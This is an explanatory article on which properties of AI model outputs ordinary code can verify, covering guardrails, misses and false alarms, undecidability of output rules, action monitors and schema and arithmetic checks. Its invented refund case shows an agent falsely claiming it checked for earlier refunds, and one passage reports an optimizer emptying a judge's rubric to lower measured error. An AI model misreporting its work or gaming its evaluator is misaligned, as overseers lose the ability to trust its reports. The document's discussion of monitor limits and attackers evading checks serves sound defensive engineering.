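# Which properties of AI model outputs can be checked by code, and which cannot

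## What a code check is and what counts as passing

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece. Companies use language models to answer customers, draft legal documents, write software and make payments. A model's errors can sound as confident as its correct answers, so developers often use ordinary software to test each output before it is used. An output here means anything a model produces, whether a paragraph, a program or a request to use a tool such as a payment system. A model that acts through tools is called an agent.

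A code check is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules to a model's output and always returns the same result for the same input. It works well for checking whether a sum is correct or a payment is within a limit. It is much worse at determining whether a source supports the sentence that cites it, or whether a text will hurt someone. An output passes if it breaks none of the rules the developer wrote, but it may still be wrong in ways those rules don't cover.

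### How a wrapper runs a check

The software around a model, called the wrapper, sends the request to the model, receives the output and runs the checks. It then passes the output on, blocks it, or returns it to the model for another try. The industry commonly calls the checking part a guardrail. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. In Guardrails AI, one of the tools the paper reviews, the developer specifies the permitted structure and data types in a fixed format, and the tool compares each output with that specification. If the output doesn't match, the tool writes a corrective prompt, the model generates a new answer, and the tool checks that answer too.

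Checks can also run earlier. OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the introductory documentation for the company's guardrails package, describes checks that run before the model call (to mask personal data, for instance), in parallel with the call, and on the finished text. Timing matters more with agents because their actions change things in the world. An action monitor is a program that sees each action an agent is about to take and can stop it. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) gives an example of why checking at that point can help. A coding agent asks to replace lines 40–52 of a file, but the file has shifted by one line since the agent read it. The edit overwrites the wrong code, but the agent reports success and no error message appears to prompt a repair.

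Many checks also need a trusted record to compare the output with. This is data that the check relies on and the model cannot alter, such as a payment log or a case-law database. In an example from Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may tell a customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A check that read only the message would pass an agent that said it had booked the flight but hadn't.

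### Asking a program and asking a model

The main alternative to code is a model judge, a language model that gives a verdict on an output. Wrapper code sends the judge the output and written criteria, then extracts a verdict from the reply. Judges can be used for questions that no fixed rule captures. In Anthropic's example test of a support agent, code confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less, and left the refund marked as processed in the database. A judge decides whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

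A judge has its own error rate, and its verdicts can vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much a model's text can vary even at the setting where it should always choose the most likely next word. The researchers sent one prompt to the same open model 1,000 times and got 80 different texts. The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on its load, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. When the researchers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The texts were short biographies of a physicist, and two differently worded judgments may still reach the same verdict, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a judge's verdict would change.

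The fix also separates two things that are easy to run together. Engineers can make a judge repeatable, at some cost in speed, and it may then give the same mistaken verdict every time. So may a code check with the wrong limit typed into it. (The "same input" in the definition of a code check includes the records it reads. A lookup can change its verdict overnight because somebody updated the database.)

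Code checks are immune to persuasion. *Local-First RSI* (2026) tested this by planting worthless edits in 11 places in a system where a model proposes edits and a gate decides which to keep. A gate that compared results with a fixed reference kept none of them, while a model judge kept 8 and was especially prone to accepting edits that praised their own quality. The judge also failed to select the one genuine improvement in all three runs. The test was small and used one modest model on a local machine, and the paper regards a judge as defensible with much stronger models. The code gate's result depends less on scale because its comparison doesn't read the praise.

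Drawing on months of running automated prompt-improvement systems on contract review and similar work, Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that a code check's rejection should always override an LLM judge's approval. This rule makes sense as long as the code check seldom rejects anything good, which a developer has to measure.

### Misses and false alarms

Any check can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a bad output that the check passes. A false alarm is a good output that the check rejects. Two fractions describe how a check fares:

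- **Precision** is the share of rejected outputs that really were bad: bad outputs rejected ÷ (bad outputs rejected + false alarms).
- **Recall** is the share of bad outputs that the check rejected: bad outputs rejected ÷ (bad outputs rejected + misses).

An experiment reported in 2026 on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, shows how much the two can differ. *Stop asking large language models to verify large language models* describes a citation filter made entirely of fixed rules. Each citation starts with 100 points. The filter subtracts points for the age of the source, features of its web domain, domains already known to be bad, and suspicious content, then rejects any citation that scores below a fixed threshold. The experiment ran the filter on 100 random draws from a pool of 50 genuine and 50 fabricated or conspiratorial entries, and about 52 of the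 draws were fabricated.

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 19 | 33 | 52 |
| Genuine | 0 | 48 | 48 |

Precision is 19 ÷ 19, or 1.00, and recall is 19 ÷ 52, or 0.37. Everything the filter rejected was a fabrication, but nearly two thirds of the fabrications passed. The rules penalized disreputable domains and conspiracy language, so an invented health claim with neither often passed. None of the penalties came from looking up the source. The author made the fabrications by hand and calls the exercise artificial, so the figures don't show how well such a filter would work in use.

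Someone who receives only the passed citations will care what fraction of them are fabricated. The filter passed 81 entries, and 33 of them (41%) were fabricated. *Can You Check That?* (2026) reports the same measure for a network-administration system that keeps a small model's answer if it passes a check and otherwise sends the request to a larger model. The weakest check had the highest error rate, with 30% of the answers it passed being wrong. No wrong answers were observed among those passed by a check that looks for explicit contradictions. Another check caught invented names and omitted clauses but could not establish that the resulting network policy had the intended meaning, and 5.6% of the answers it passed were wrong.

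Raising a check's recall, the share of bad outputs it catches, usually also raises the number of false alarms. Althoubi measured this tradeoff on 9,930 terminal commands, of which 1,986 were valid and the rest deliberately broken. Two exact tests, whether the command parses and whether the program it names exists, caught half of the broken commands and rejected no valid ones. Adding a test that compared each command's options with a list extracted from the program's help pages raised recall to 0.958 and lowered precision only to 0.975, but the full set of tests now rejected 198 valid commands, a tenth of the total valid. All 198 used a real option that was missing from the extracted list.

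That precision of 0.975 would be much lower in ordinary work, because four fifths of the commands in the benchmark were broken. Suppose an agent gets one command in twenty wrong, and the check rejects the same shares of bad and good commands as before. Out of 10,000 commands, 500 are bad, and the check rejects about 479 of them. It also rejects about 950 of the 9,500 good ones. Precision falls to roughly 0.34, so about two in three rejections are false alarms. A precision figure is therefore of little use without the share of bad outputs in the test.

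Model judges can also wrongly reject many valid outputs. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, detected many forged citations but also flagged nearly half of the legitimate ones.

### Verified, rejected, unresolved

Sometimes a check cannot determine whether an output passes or fails. The database may be offline, the record may be incomplete, or the text may be too garbled to parse. For some properties, no program can always finish with the right answer. A sound check therefore has three possible verdicts. *Verified* means the output passed the required tests, *rejected* means it failed at least one, and *unresolved* means the check lacked the information or authority to decide.

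A check with only two verdicts must count unresolved cases as either passes or failures, and both choices mislead. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, ran model-written citations through a program that searches two scholarly databases and labels each citation existing, unresolved or fabricated. They then checked a sample of 100 by hand, including 35 that the program had left unresolved. Of those, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 could not be settled by the human checkers either. Counting unresolved citations as passes would have let through at least 16 fabrications, while counting them as failures would have labeled 4 real works as fake, along with 15 whose status nobody had established. Unresolved citations made up 36–61% of the total in nearly every test condition. The models date from around 2024 and newer ones may well invent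 fewer references, but the problem of how to classify unresolved cases does not depend on the model.

Software can also treat a check that failed to run as passed, without anyone choosing that. By default, OpenAI's guardrails package reports such a check as not triggered, and the system continues. This can happen when the check's settings name a model that does not exist. The documentation calls this default behavior fail-safe mode. Developers who want an error instead must turn on a stricter setting.

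Wahi describes a case in which a model judge rated codebases from 1 to 5, and an optimizer, also a language model, kept rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the judge returned prose without ratings, and the software that read its answers filled in a 3 every time. Because 3 is close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the system adopted the rewritten instructions as its best version so far.

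Some deployed checkers do keep these distinctions. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, Amazon's documentation for a service that tests model answers against a company's written rules, lists seven possible results. VALID and INVALID correspond to verified and rejected. The other five are for different reasons the service may reach neither verdict, including ambiguous text, contradictory premises and an input too complex to process. Language models translate the answer into logic, and a conventional program then tests the logic against the rules.

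Even a VALID result covers only the parts of the answer that the models managed to translate. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. If the rules contain no variable for whether a note is genuine, the check can return VALID for that claim. Any report that an output is "verified" should therefore specify what was verified, such as that an amount is below a limit or that a quotation appears in a document, because the result doesn't apply to the rest of the output.

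How to handle an unresolved output depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The EA Forum essay recommends withholding approval and sending the case to a person. Althoubi's checker is more lenient. It allows a command when the program's help pages yield no list of options, and the version meant for deployment warns about a doubtful option without blocking the command. This leniency is reasonable for a mistyped option, which will often cause a visible error anyway, but it would be a poor policy for a bank transfer.

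### An invented case: the refund

The following case is invented, apart from the law in it. Late in 2026, a customer of a British travel company cancels a booking and asks for a refund. The company's AI agent can read the booking system and request payments. It tells the customer that the refund is £300.90, which is three nights at £118 less a 15% fee. It cites regulation 14 of *The Package Travel and Linked Travel Arrangements Regulations 2018* and quotes the deadline for refunds, "not later than 14 days after the package travel contract is terminated". It also says that it has checked for earlier refunds on the booking. Then it requests a payment of £300.90.

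Regulation 14 applies to package travel contracts. Under regulation 2(5) of the 2018 Regulations, a package combines at least two different types of travel service for the same trip, such as a flight and a hotel. This customer had booked only hotel nights.

| | In the agent's message or payment request | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | Three nights | The booking record shows two nights |
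| Legal basis | Regulation 14, with a quotation | The quotation matches the published text; the rule covers packages, and the booking was for a hotel alone |
| Earlier refunds | The agent says it checked | The log of the agent's tool use shows no search for them |
| Payee account | An account number | The number came from the customer's message |

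## How to decide whether a property can be checked by code

A program can easily test some of the claims in the refund message. For instance, it can confirm that the arithmetic is correct and find that the number of nights doesn't match the booking record. Whether regulation 14 entitles this customer to anything is harder to test. Before writing any checks, a developer can sort such claims by asking whether the rule is precise enough to have a right answer, what that answer depends on, and whether a program can always reach it within acceptable time and resources.

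### Is the rule precise enough to have a right answer?

Code can check a property only if the requirement states what to compare. For example, a program can't check "Refunds must be fair", but it can check "No refund may exceed what the customer paid" once the developer has decided whether card fees count. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat explicit requirements as a precondition for any justified confidence in a system. They observe that AI projects often have none, which leaves no basis for assurance.

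Even simple rules require decisions about which text to count. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) used 36 code checks to test models on rules such as avoiding the letter "e" or writing exactly three paragraphs. Its software removes bold and italic marks but keeps bullet points. If a model revises its answer midway, the software counts only the last version.

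Many instructions mix a precise part with a vague one. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) splits a request for exactly ten funny poems into two checks. Code counts the poems, so at least the count is exact, and a trained classifier labels each poem as funny or not.

Other rules are hard to split. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, point out that "dangerous" is partly subjective, since Alice may consider a program safe if it damages Bob but not her. Their proofs avoid this problem by assuming that someone has already identified a dangerous program and treating every program that behaves identically as dangerous too. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a tool for verifying model outputs, notes that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. A developer can write a precise substitute, such as a list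 of forbidden chemicals, and a program can enforce that list exactly, but the program can't determine whether the list captures the harm.

### What does the verdict depend on?

One way to decide whether code can check a property from the output alone is to ask whether two identical outputs could deserve different verdicts. "You booked three nights" can be true for one customer and false for another, so a program needs the booking record as well as the sentence to check whether it is true.

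Bloomfield and Rushby give a harder example, in which a user asks a model to rewrite a passage. The user may be a non-native speaker who wants help with the language, or may be committing plagiarism. The request and the rewritten text could be the same in both cases, so even a better program for reading the text couldn't distinguish them.

The refund case, with a script added, gives an example of each kind of dependence:

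| The verdict depends on | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone | Three nights at £118 less 15% comes to £300.90 | Arithmetic |
| The text and a trusted record | The customer booked three nights | The booking record |
| Meaning | Regulation 14 supports the claim that a refund is due | A judgment about what the regulation and the claim mean |
| Effects when run or read | A script that the agent writes to tidy the booking files deletes no live booking | What the script does when it runs |
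| The state of the model | The agent meant to deceive when it wrote that it had checked for earlier refunds | Evidence about the model beyond its message |

The log of the agent's tool use can't show whether the agent was mistaken or deceitful, because the log and the agent's message could be the same in both cases.

Code can check many properties using the text alone. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) took about 5,000 prompts and extracted 8,887 requirements that code can test. Nearly a third required particular words or phrases, and another 22% set the number of paragraphs. The prompts came from a collection with many such requirements, so ordinary requests probably contain fewer. The paper uses other scoring methods for meaning and quality.

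A check will be weak if its designer mistakes what the property depends on. Whether a cited work exists depends on a record, but the citation filter described earlier never looked any work up, and most of the fabrications passed.

### Does some program always finish with the right answer?

A rule is decidable if some program always finishes and correctly determines whether an output follows the rule. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) uses a ban on certain phrases as its example. The program reads the output one character at a time and tracks how much of a banned phrase it has just read, taking one step per character. The same kind of program can check some rules that depend on context, such as a ban on a word unless a certain other word comes right after it. Checking that brackets match needs a more powerful program, but that rule is decidable too.

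A program that searches for banned phrases can check wording exactly, but not meaning. If a developer bans "your refund has been paid", the sentence "the money is already in your account" still passes.

A decidable rule may still take too much computation to check. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a rule that a program must stop within 100 steps. The program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, so a checker can test it on every input of that length. Even with only two possible symbols, there are 2<sup>100</sup> such inputs, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A developer would look for a shortcut or choose a different rule. If the rule only requires the program to stop eventually, no checker can get every case right, however long the checker runs.

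### A perfect check exists only for a decidable rule

Amer and colleagues connect decidability to model outputs with a short theorem. The theorem assumes that the model can produce any finite text, given the right prompt and random choices. In the theorem, the rule is a fixed set of forbidden texts, and a check is any program that takes a prompt and an output and always finishes with a verdict of pass or block. A check is perfect if it has no misses and no false alarms.

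By the theorem, a perfect check exists exactly when the rule is decidable. If the rule is undecidable, every check errs on infinitely many outputs.

One direction is immediate. If a program decides the rule, a developer can use that program as the check. For the other direction, suppose that someone has a perfect check. The following steps then decide the rule for any text:

1. List every combination of prompt and random choices in a fixed order, and run the model on each until it produces the text. This search always ends, because the model can produce every text.
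2. Give the check that text and the prompt that produced it.
3. Return the check's verdict, which is right because the check is perfect.

Suppose a check erred on only a finite number of texts. A corrected program could look up those texts in a list of right verdicts and run the check on all others. It would never err, so the rule would be decidable. This holds even if nobody knows how to compile the list, because a rule is decidable as long as a correct program exists. Any check for an undecidable rule must therefore err on infinitely many texts. If it has no misses, it must raise infinitely many false alarms, and vice versa.

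The proof doesn't depend on how the check works, so it also applies to a model judge. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable rule, any check that makes random choices is wrong at least half the time on some output. The model doesn't need to be able to produce every text, only the family of texts that makes the rule undecidable. For rules about what programs do, that family consists of fairly simple programs.

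### Why no program can predict what every program will do

The halting problem is to determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no program can solve it. Suppose such a program existed, called Predictor. Anyone could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses Predictor to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. Contrary then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". If Contrary is given its own text, Predictor's answer about it is wrong either way, so Predictor cannot exist.

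Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 dissertation. He proved that any property that depends only on what a program does is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it. This is known as Rice's theorem.

The proof shows that a check for any of these properties would solve the halting problem. For example, a check that could always tell from a program's text whether it would delete the booking records could also be used to tell whether any program halts. Given a program whose halting is in doubt, we can build a new program that first runs the doubtful one, without letting it touch anything outside, and then deletes the records. The new program deletes the records exactly when the doubtful one halts. The same argument works for any other behavior. If a program that does nothing already has the property, the argument works for the opposite property.

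Rice's original theorem is about the results programs return. Amer and colleagues prove a version about the actions programs take, because a program can do damage without returning a result.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers above 2, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026. Test runs of up to a million steps found nothing wrong, but they could not rule out a counterexample further on.

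For a rule of the form "never do this", a check can return "rejected" for every unsafe program, because running the program for long enough will eventually expose the violation. But no method can return "verified" for every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. A rule such as "every customer eventually gets an answer" is even harder to check. Pérez-Acle proves that no method can confirm all violations of it either, since a customer who is still waiting may get an answer later.

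Developers can often avoid the problem by restricting what the model may write. If every program the model writes is sure to stop within a number of steps that the checker can calculate from its text, the checker can run it. A payment request with fixed fields for the amount and the account is even more restricted. Developers can also accept false alarms. Hamlen and colleagues describe a checker that accepts only programs that stop within 100 steps. It never accepts a program that runs forever, but it also rejects programs that take longer to stop.

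Amer and colleagues also apply their theorem to truth. A theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that a rule forbidding every false statement of arithmetic and no true one is undecidable. The difficulty comes from general statements such as Goldbach's conjecture, so it doesn't affect sums like the one in the refund message.

Amer and colleagues also consider texts that lead a reader to do harm. The rule against these is undecidable if the reader will carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. People can't do that, and Amer and colleagues say that the result is not a theorem about persuasion. Checking whether a message will hurt someone is already difficult before decidability becomes an issue, because the rule is vague and facts about the reader are missing.

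### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

An action monitor checks a program's actions as it runs, so it doesn't have to predict them. If the rule forbids deleting the booking records, the monitor stops the program when it is about to delete them. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed list of forbidden actions, such a monitor prevents every listed action and never stops a program that performs none of them. No check could have identified all the offending programs from their text.

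The theory goes back to Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which examines what rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program and stop it. One example is a rule that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state where it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to a second state, where it stops any attempt to send a message. The monitor has to store only whether the program has read a file, and it needs no information about the future beyond the program's next step.

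A monitor of this kind can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which are rules that a program breaks at a definite point, after which nothing can undo the violation. The rule that a seller must eventually deliver what a customer has paid for is not a safety property, because a seller who is late may still deliver. The monitor can block every action except delivery once the seller has taken payment, but the seller may then do nothing. Rules against leaking secrets may not be safety properties either, because detecting a leak can require comparing what the program did with what it would have done if the secret had been different, and the monitor has only one run to check.

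Some safety properties can't be enforced either. "No user waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't keep time from passing.

Schneider adds that the monitor works only if it sees every relevant step and can stop the program, and if the program cannot alter it. The definition of the action must also be complete. There may be many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and a monitor that recognizes only the obvious ones will enforce a weaker rule than its owner intended.

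Whether a monitor can enforce a rule exactly therefore depends on how the developer words it. "Send no email to outside addresses" names an action that a monitor can check, but "Send no misleading email" requires a judgment about the text, which is no easier to make at the moment of sending. Amer and colleagues prove that if the rule about the text is undecidable, no monitor can enforce it exactly at delivery. In the refund case, a monitor can keep every payment within a fixed limit, but to stop payments that the customer isn't owed, it needs the booking record and an interpretation of the law.

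Hamlen and colleagues note that a monitor may catch a violation after the program has already done half its work, which someone may then have to undo. A check on the text finds the problem before the program runs, so it's worth doing even where it can't be exact.

### Real outputs have a maximum length

The theorem assumes that a model can produce any text, but no deployed model can, because each has a length limit. The limit makes the number of possible outputs finite, so a perfect check always exists in the form of a table that lists the right verdict for each output. Amer and colleagues accept this objection in their paper.

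For an undecidable rule, no general method can take a length limit and produce a perfect check for texts up to that length. Such a method would make the rule decidable, because anyone could test any text by measuring it, producing the check for its length and running that check.

The table contains the correct verdict on Pérez-Acle's program, which is only a few lines long and so fits within any realistic limit. But to fill in that entry, someone would first have to settle Goldbach's conjecture. The table would also be absurdly large. With 100 possible symbols for each character, there are 10<sup>2000</sup> texts of 1,000 characters alone.

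This reply rules out only a single method that works for every length. A particular system with a particular limit may still have a perfect check that someone can find, and that check may take little compute. The objection is therefore correct that undecidability alone doesn't show that any real product is impossible to check.

Computing time is often the more serious obstacle for bounded systems. A rule that covers only what a program does within a time limit is decidable, because the checker can run the program for that long. Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker must take nearly the whole time limit on some programs, so checking them is barely faster than running them. Franco and Gershenson find that checking the safety of an agent with limited context and running time is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows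 only moderately with the size of the problem. No known method solves all such problems quickly. Both results describe the worst case, and many programs are far easier to check.

### The theorem sets no minimum on average error

A check that errs on infinitely many texts may still err very rarely, because a model may almost never produce those texts. Amer and colleagues show that a very low error rate is consistent with the theorem. For any model, some finite set of texts accounts for more than 99% of its output. A check that passes the permitted texts in that set and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden text, and it blocks a permitted one less than 1% of the time. The same construction works for any share below 100%. Someone would still have to determine which texts in the set are permitted, and for an undecidable rule no single method can do that for every set.

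Pérez-Acle's simulations support the same conclusion. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, the theoretical obstacle seldom mattered, and the hard cases were mostly ones that someone had deliberately made hard.

The error rates in the earlier experiments had more ordinary causes than undecidability, such as the missing lookup and an incomplete list of command options. Better engineering can fix both.

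Attackers change the calculation because they look for the rare texts on which a check fails. Amer and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the expected loss each time someone uses the system:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the probability that the user is an attacker, σ is the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the check, and λ is the minimum cost of such an output. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and each success costs at least £10,000. The expected loss is at least £5 per use, even if the check is almost never wrong on ordinary traffic. The bound also applies to decidable rules if an attacker can find forbidden outputs that the check misses.

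Cryptographic results also limit filters, since under certain assumptions there are cases where an exact filter exists but no efficient one does.

Some requirements say that a system must never produce a certain kind of output, defined by its meaning or effect. Amer and colleagues conclude that such a requirement is better written as a tolerated error rate for a stated use and a stated attacker. If the harm comes from an action that a monitor can detect and stop, they recommend controlling the action instead of judging the text of the request.

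## Checking format, arithmetic and internal consistency

A program can make some checks using only the output. In the refund case, it can confirm that the agent's payment request contains an amount and an account number, which the payment system requires, and that the amount follows from the figures in the agent's message.

### Form

Developers describe the form they want in a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields an output must contain and the kind of value each may hold. They usually apply it to JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields inside curly brackets. A schema for the refund request might require an amount greater than zero, a currency from a fixed list and an eight-digit account number. A validator first parses the text, which fails if, for example, a closing bracket is missing. It then compares each field with the schema and reports any that are missing or of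 the wrong kind.

Developers can also prevent most failures of form while the model is writing. To choose each token (a word or part of a word), the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and picks one. Constrained decoding adds a step to this loop, which *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) sets out as an algorithm:

1. A parser reads the text so far and works out which tokens could come next without breaking the grammar.
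2. The software gives every other token a probability of zero.
3. It picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and starts again.

*Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives the example of a simple JSON grammar in which only two tokens can follow an opening curly bracket: a quotation mark, which begins a field name, or a closing bracket, which leaves the object empty. The extra step takes little time because software can work out the permitted tokens for each parser state once per schema and then look them up (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

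If the parser is exact, any text the model completes will fit the grammar. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that the model may still not finish, or the content may be wrong. A model that reaches its length limit halfway through a list, for example, leaves invalid JSON. Some schemas are also hard to convert into a grammar. The conversion script used in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) failed on certain schemas in a set of 100 tasks. A survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), reports that a grammar with room for only the final answer can weaken a model's reasoning, and that one remedy is a grammar that lets the model write out its reasoning first.

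### Valid JSON with the wrong values

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often well-formed answers are also right in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. They gave 21 models questions about 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 PDF documents and 115 meetings (one model couldn't fit the meetings into its context). Every model received the documents and meetings as text, so the scores don't depend on how well the models handle images or sound. One question asks whether two film directors have the same nationality. Its schema requires a list of the directors with their nationalities, a true-or-false answer and an explanation.

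The benchmark's software validated each answer and compared every value with a reference answer that people prepared with a model's help. Value accuracy is the share of reference values that the model reproduced exactly. An answer that broke the schema scored zero.

| Source material | Best value accuracy | Model | That model's rate of valid JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.0% | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% |
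| Images | 67.2% | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% |
| Audio | 23.7% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% |

GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON for 99.97% of the text questions, but only 48.6% of its answers were correct in every field. In one meeting, the participants gave a product's target age as 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35". A schema can't catch this error because both are valid age ranges.

The scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat. A model got no credit for writing "First of December" where the reference had "December 1st", or for listing the right items in a different order. On a measure that gives partial credit for shared words, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.4% on the meetings. The models also predate the current generation and ran with reasoning switched off where possible, so newer ones may well do better.

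Singh and colleagues also tested three models on the meeting questions with the providers' schema enforcement turned on. Value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points, and GPT-5.4's rate of valid JSON fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. A developer who uses a provider's schema enforcement should therefore still run a validator on the result.

### Recomputing a figure

To check a calculated figure, a program has to reconstruct the calculation. For the refund message, it would go through these steps:

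1. **Extract the figures.** The message gives three nights, £118 a night, a 15% fee and a refund of £300.90.
2. **Rebuild the formula.** The refund is nights × nightly rate × (1 − fee).
3. **Fix the units and rounding.** The amounts are in pounds, rounded to the nearest penny.
4. **Recompute.** 3 × £118 = £354, and £354 × 0.85 = £300.90.
5. **Compare.** The two amounts match, so the figure passes.

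However, the booking record shows two nights. If the program takes the number of nights from there, it gets 2 × £118 × 0.85 = £200.60, which differs from the agent's refund by £100.30, so the check fails. The agent multiplied correctly but used the wrong number of nights. Recomputing a figure from the agent's own message tests only whether the numbers in it are consistent with one another, not whether they are correct.

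The formula can be wrong too. Suppose the company's terms apply the 15% fee to the first night only. The correct refund for two nights is then £236 − £17.70 = £218.30, and a program that copied its formula from the agent's message would not detect the error. A developer should take the formula from the company's terms and the inputs from its records. The program then calculates the refund itself and uses the agent's figure only for comparison.

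*TaxCalcBench* (2025) gives a model a taxpayer's details, asks for a complete US tax return and compares the result line by line with a return that experts prepared and a conventional tax program verified. Strict scoring requires every line to match exactly, while lenient scoring allows a difference of up to $5 on each line. *TaxCalcBench* treats only the strict score as ultimately meaningful, because the tax authority expects an exact return.

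In other settings, checks must allow some tolerance because honest writers round their figures. *FinGround* (2026) tested a language-model checker on 50 financial claims whose figures were wrong by no more than 5%. The checker caught 71.4%. Numerical tolerance thresholds caught 89% but raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points.

Code can't recompute a single figure when there are no others to compare it with. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), a small model called Mistral-7B had to give current share prices from memory, and it put Apple at $134.70 when the price was $346.96. That answer contains no inconsistency for code to detect. When the researchers supplied live prices, the model got all ten companies right.

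### Recomputing p-values with statcheck

Psychologists were recomputing published figures well before language models were widely used. Their best-known tool, statcheck, checks p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. Papers usually report the p-value beside the two numbers needed to calculate it, a test statistic and the degrees of freedom, which depend largely on the sample size.

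In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on 30,717 articles. The program converts an article to plain text and searches for results in the American Psychological Association's standard format, such as "t(37) = −4.93, p < .001". It then recalculates each p-value and compares it with the reported one.

The comparison has to allow for rounding. A paper might report t(28) = 2.0 and p < .05. A t of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, which would contradict the paper. But the unrounded t could be anywhere from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives p-values between .0498 and .0613. Part of that range is below .05, so statcheck accepts the result.

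Statcheck found 258,105 p-values in 16,695 articles. About half of these articles (49.6%) contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% contained one that changed whether the result was significant. An inconsistency doesn't show which number is wrong. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of an author who types F(2,56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03. Statcheck flags the result even though the p-value is correct.

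Nuijten and Polanin (2020) report in *statcheck* that the program flags between 85.3% and 100% of inconsistent results, depending on its settings, and correctly accepts between 96.0% and 100% of consistent ones. Nuijten helped develop the program, but *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) reports similar accuracy. Of the 252 tests that statcheck had read, it flagged all 29 inconsistent ones and wrongly flagged five others.

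A critic used the developers' own data and reached a very different result. A 2017 postscript to Schmidt (2016), *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, counts the 435 of 1,120 results that statcheck never read. The program correctly flagged 29 inconsistent results and missed an estimated 27, so its recall was 29 ÷ 56, or 51.8%. It also raised 19 false alarms, so its precision was 29 ÷ 48, or 60.4%.

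Much of the disagreement is about how to treat results that statcheck can't read. The high figures describe how accurately it checks the results it can read, which is useful to an author who writes in the standard format. Someone who wants to know whether a whole article is free of such errors needs a figure closer to Schmidt's. Software that reports "no errors found" for an article it could barely read is counting unresolved cases as passes.

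### Where recomputation breaks

Extraction is the weakest step. Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with a manual search of 49 articles and found that it extracted only 67.5% of the results. Most of the others were in tables or had an extra number between the test statistic and the p-value. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested 187 invented snippets and found that a semicolon in place of a comma could make statcheck miss a result. Böschen has written a rival extraction tool, and invented snippets can't show how often such formats occur in real articles, but anyone can reproduce the failures.

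A program may also read a result and apply the wrong formula to it. Böschen labeled a made-up statistic with each letter of the alphabet, in capitals and lower case. Statcheck recognized 46 of the 52 versions and wrongly calculated p-values for 43 of them as if they were chi-square statistics.

Other false alarms come from assumptions that the text doesn't state. Statcheck treats every test as looking for effects in both directions unless the article contains a word such as "one-tailed". It also doesn't detect when researchers have multiplied their p-values by the number of tests they ran, a common correction, so it flags the corrected values as inconsistent. The developers first thought such corrections were rare, but their follow-up study, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), found them more common, though not common enough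 to explain the high error rates in psychology.

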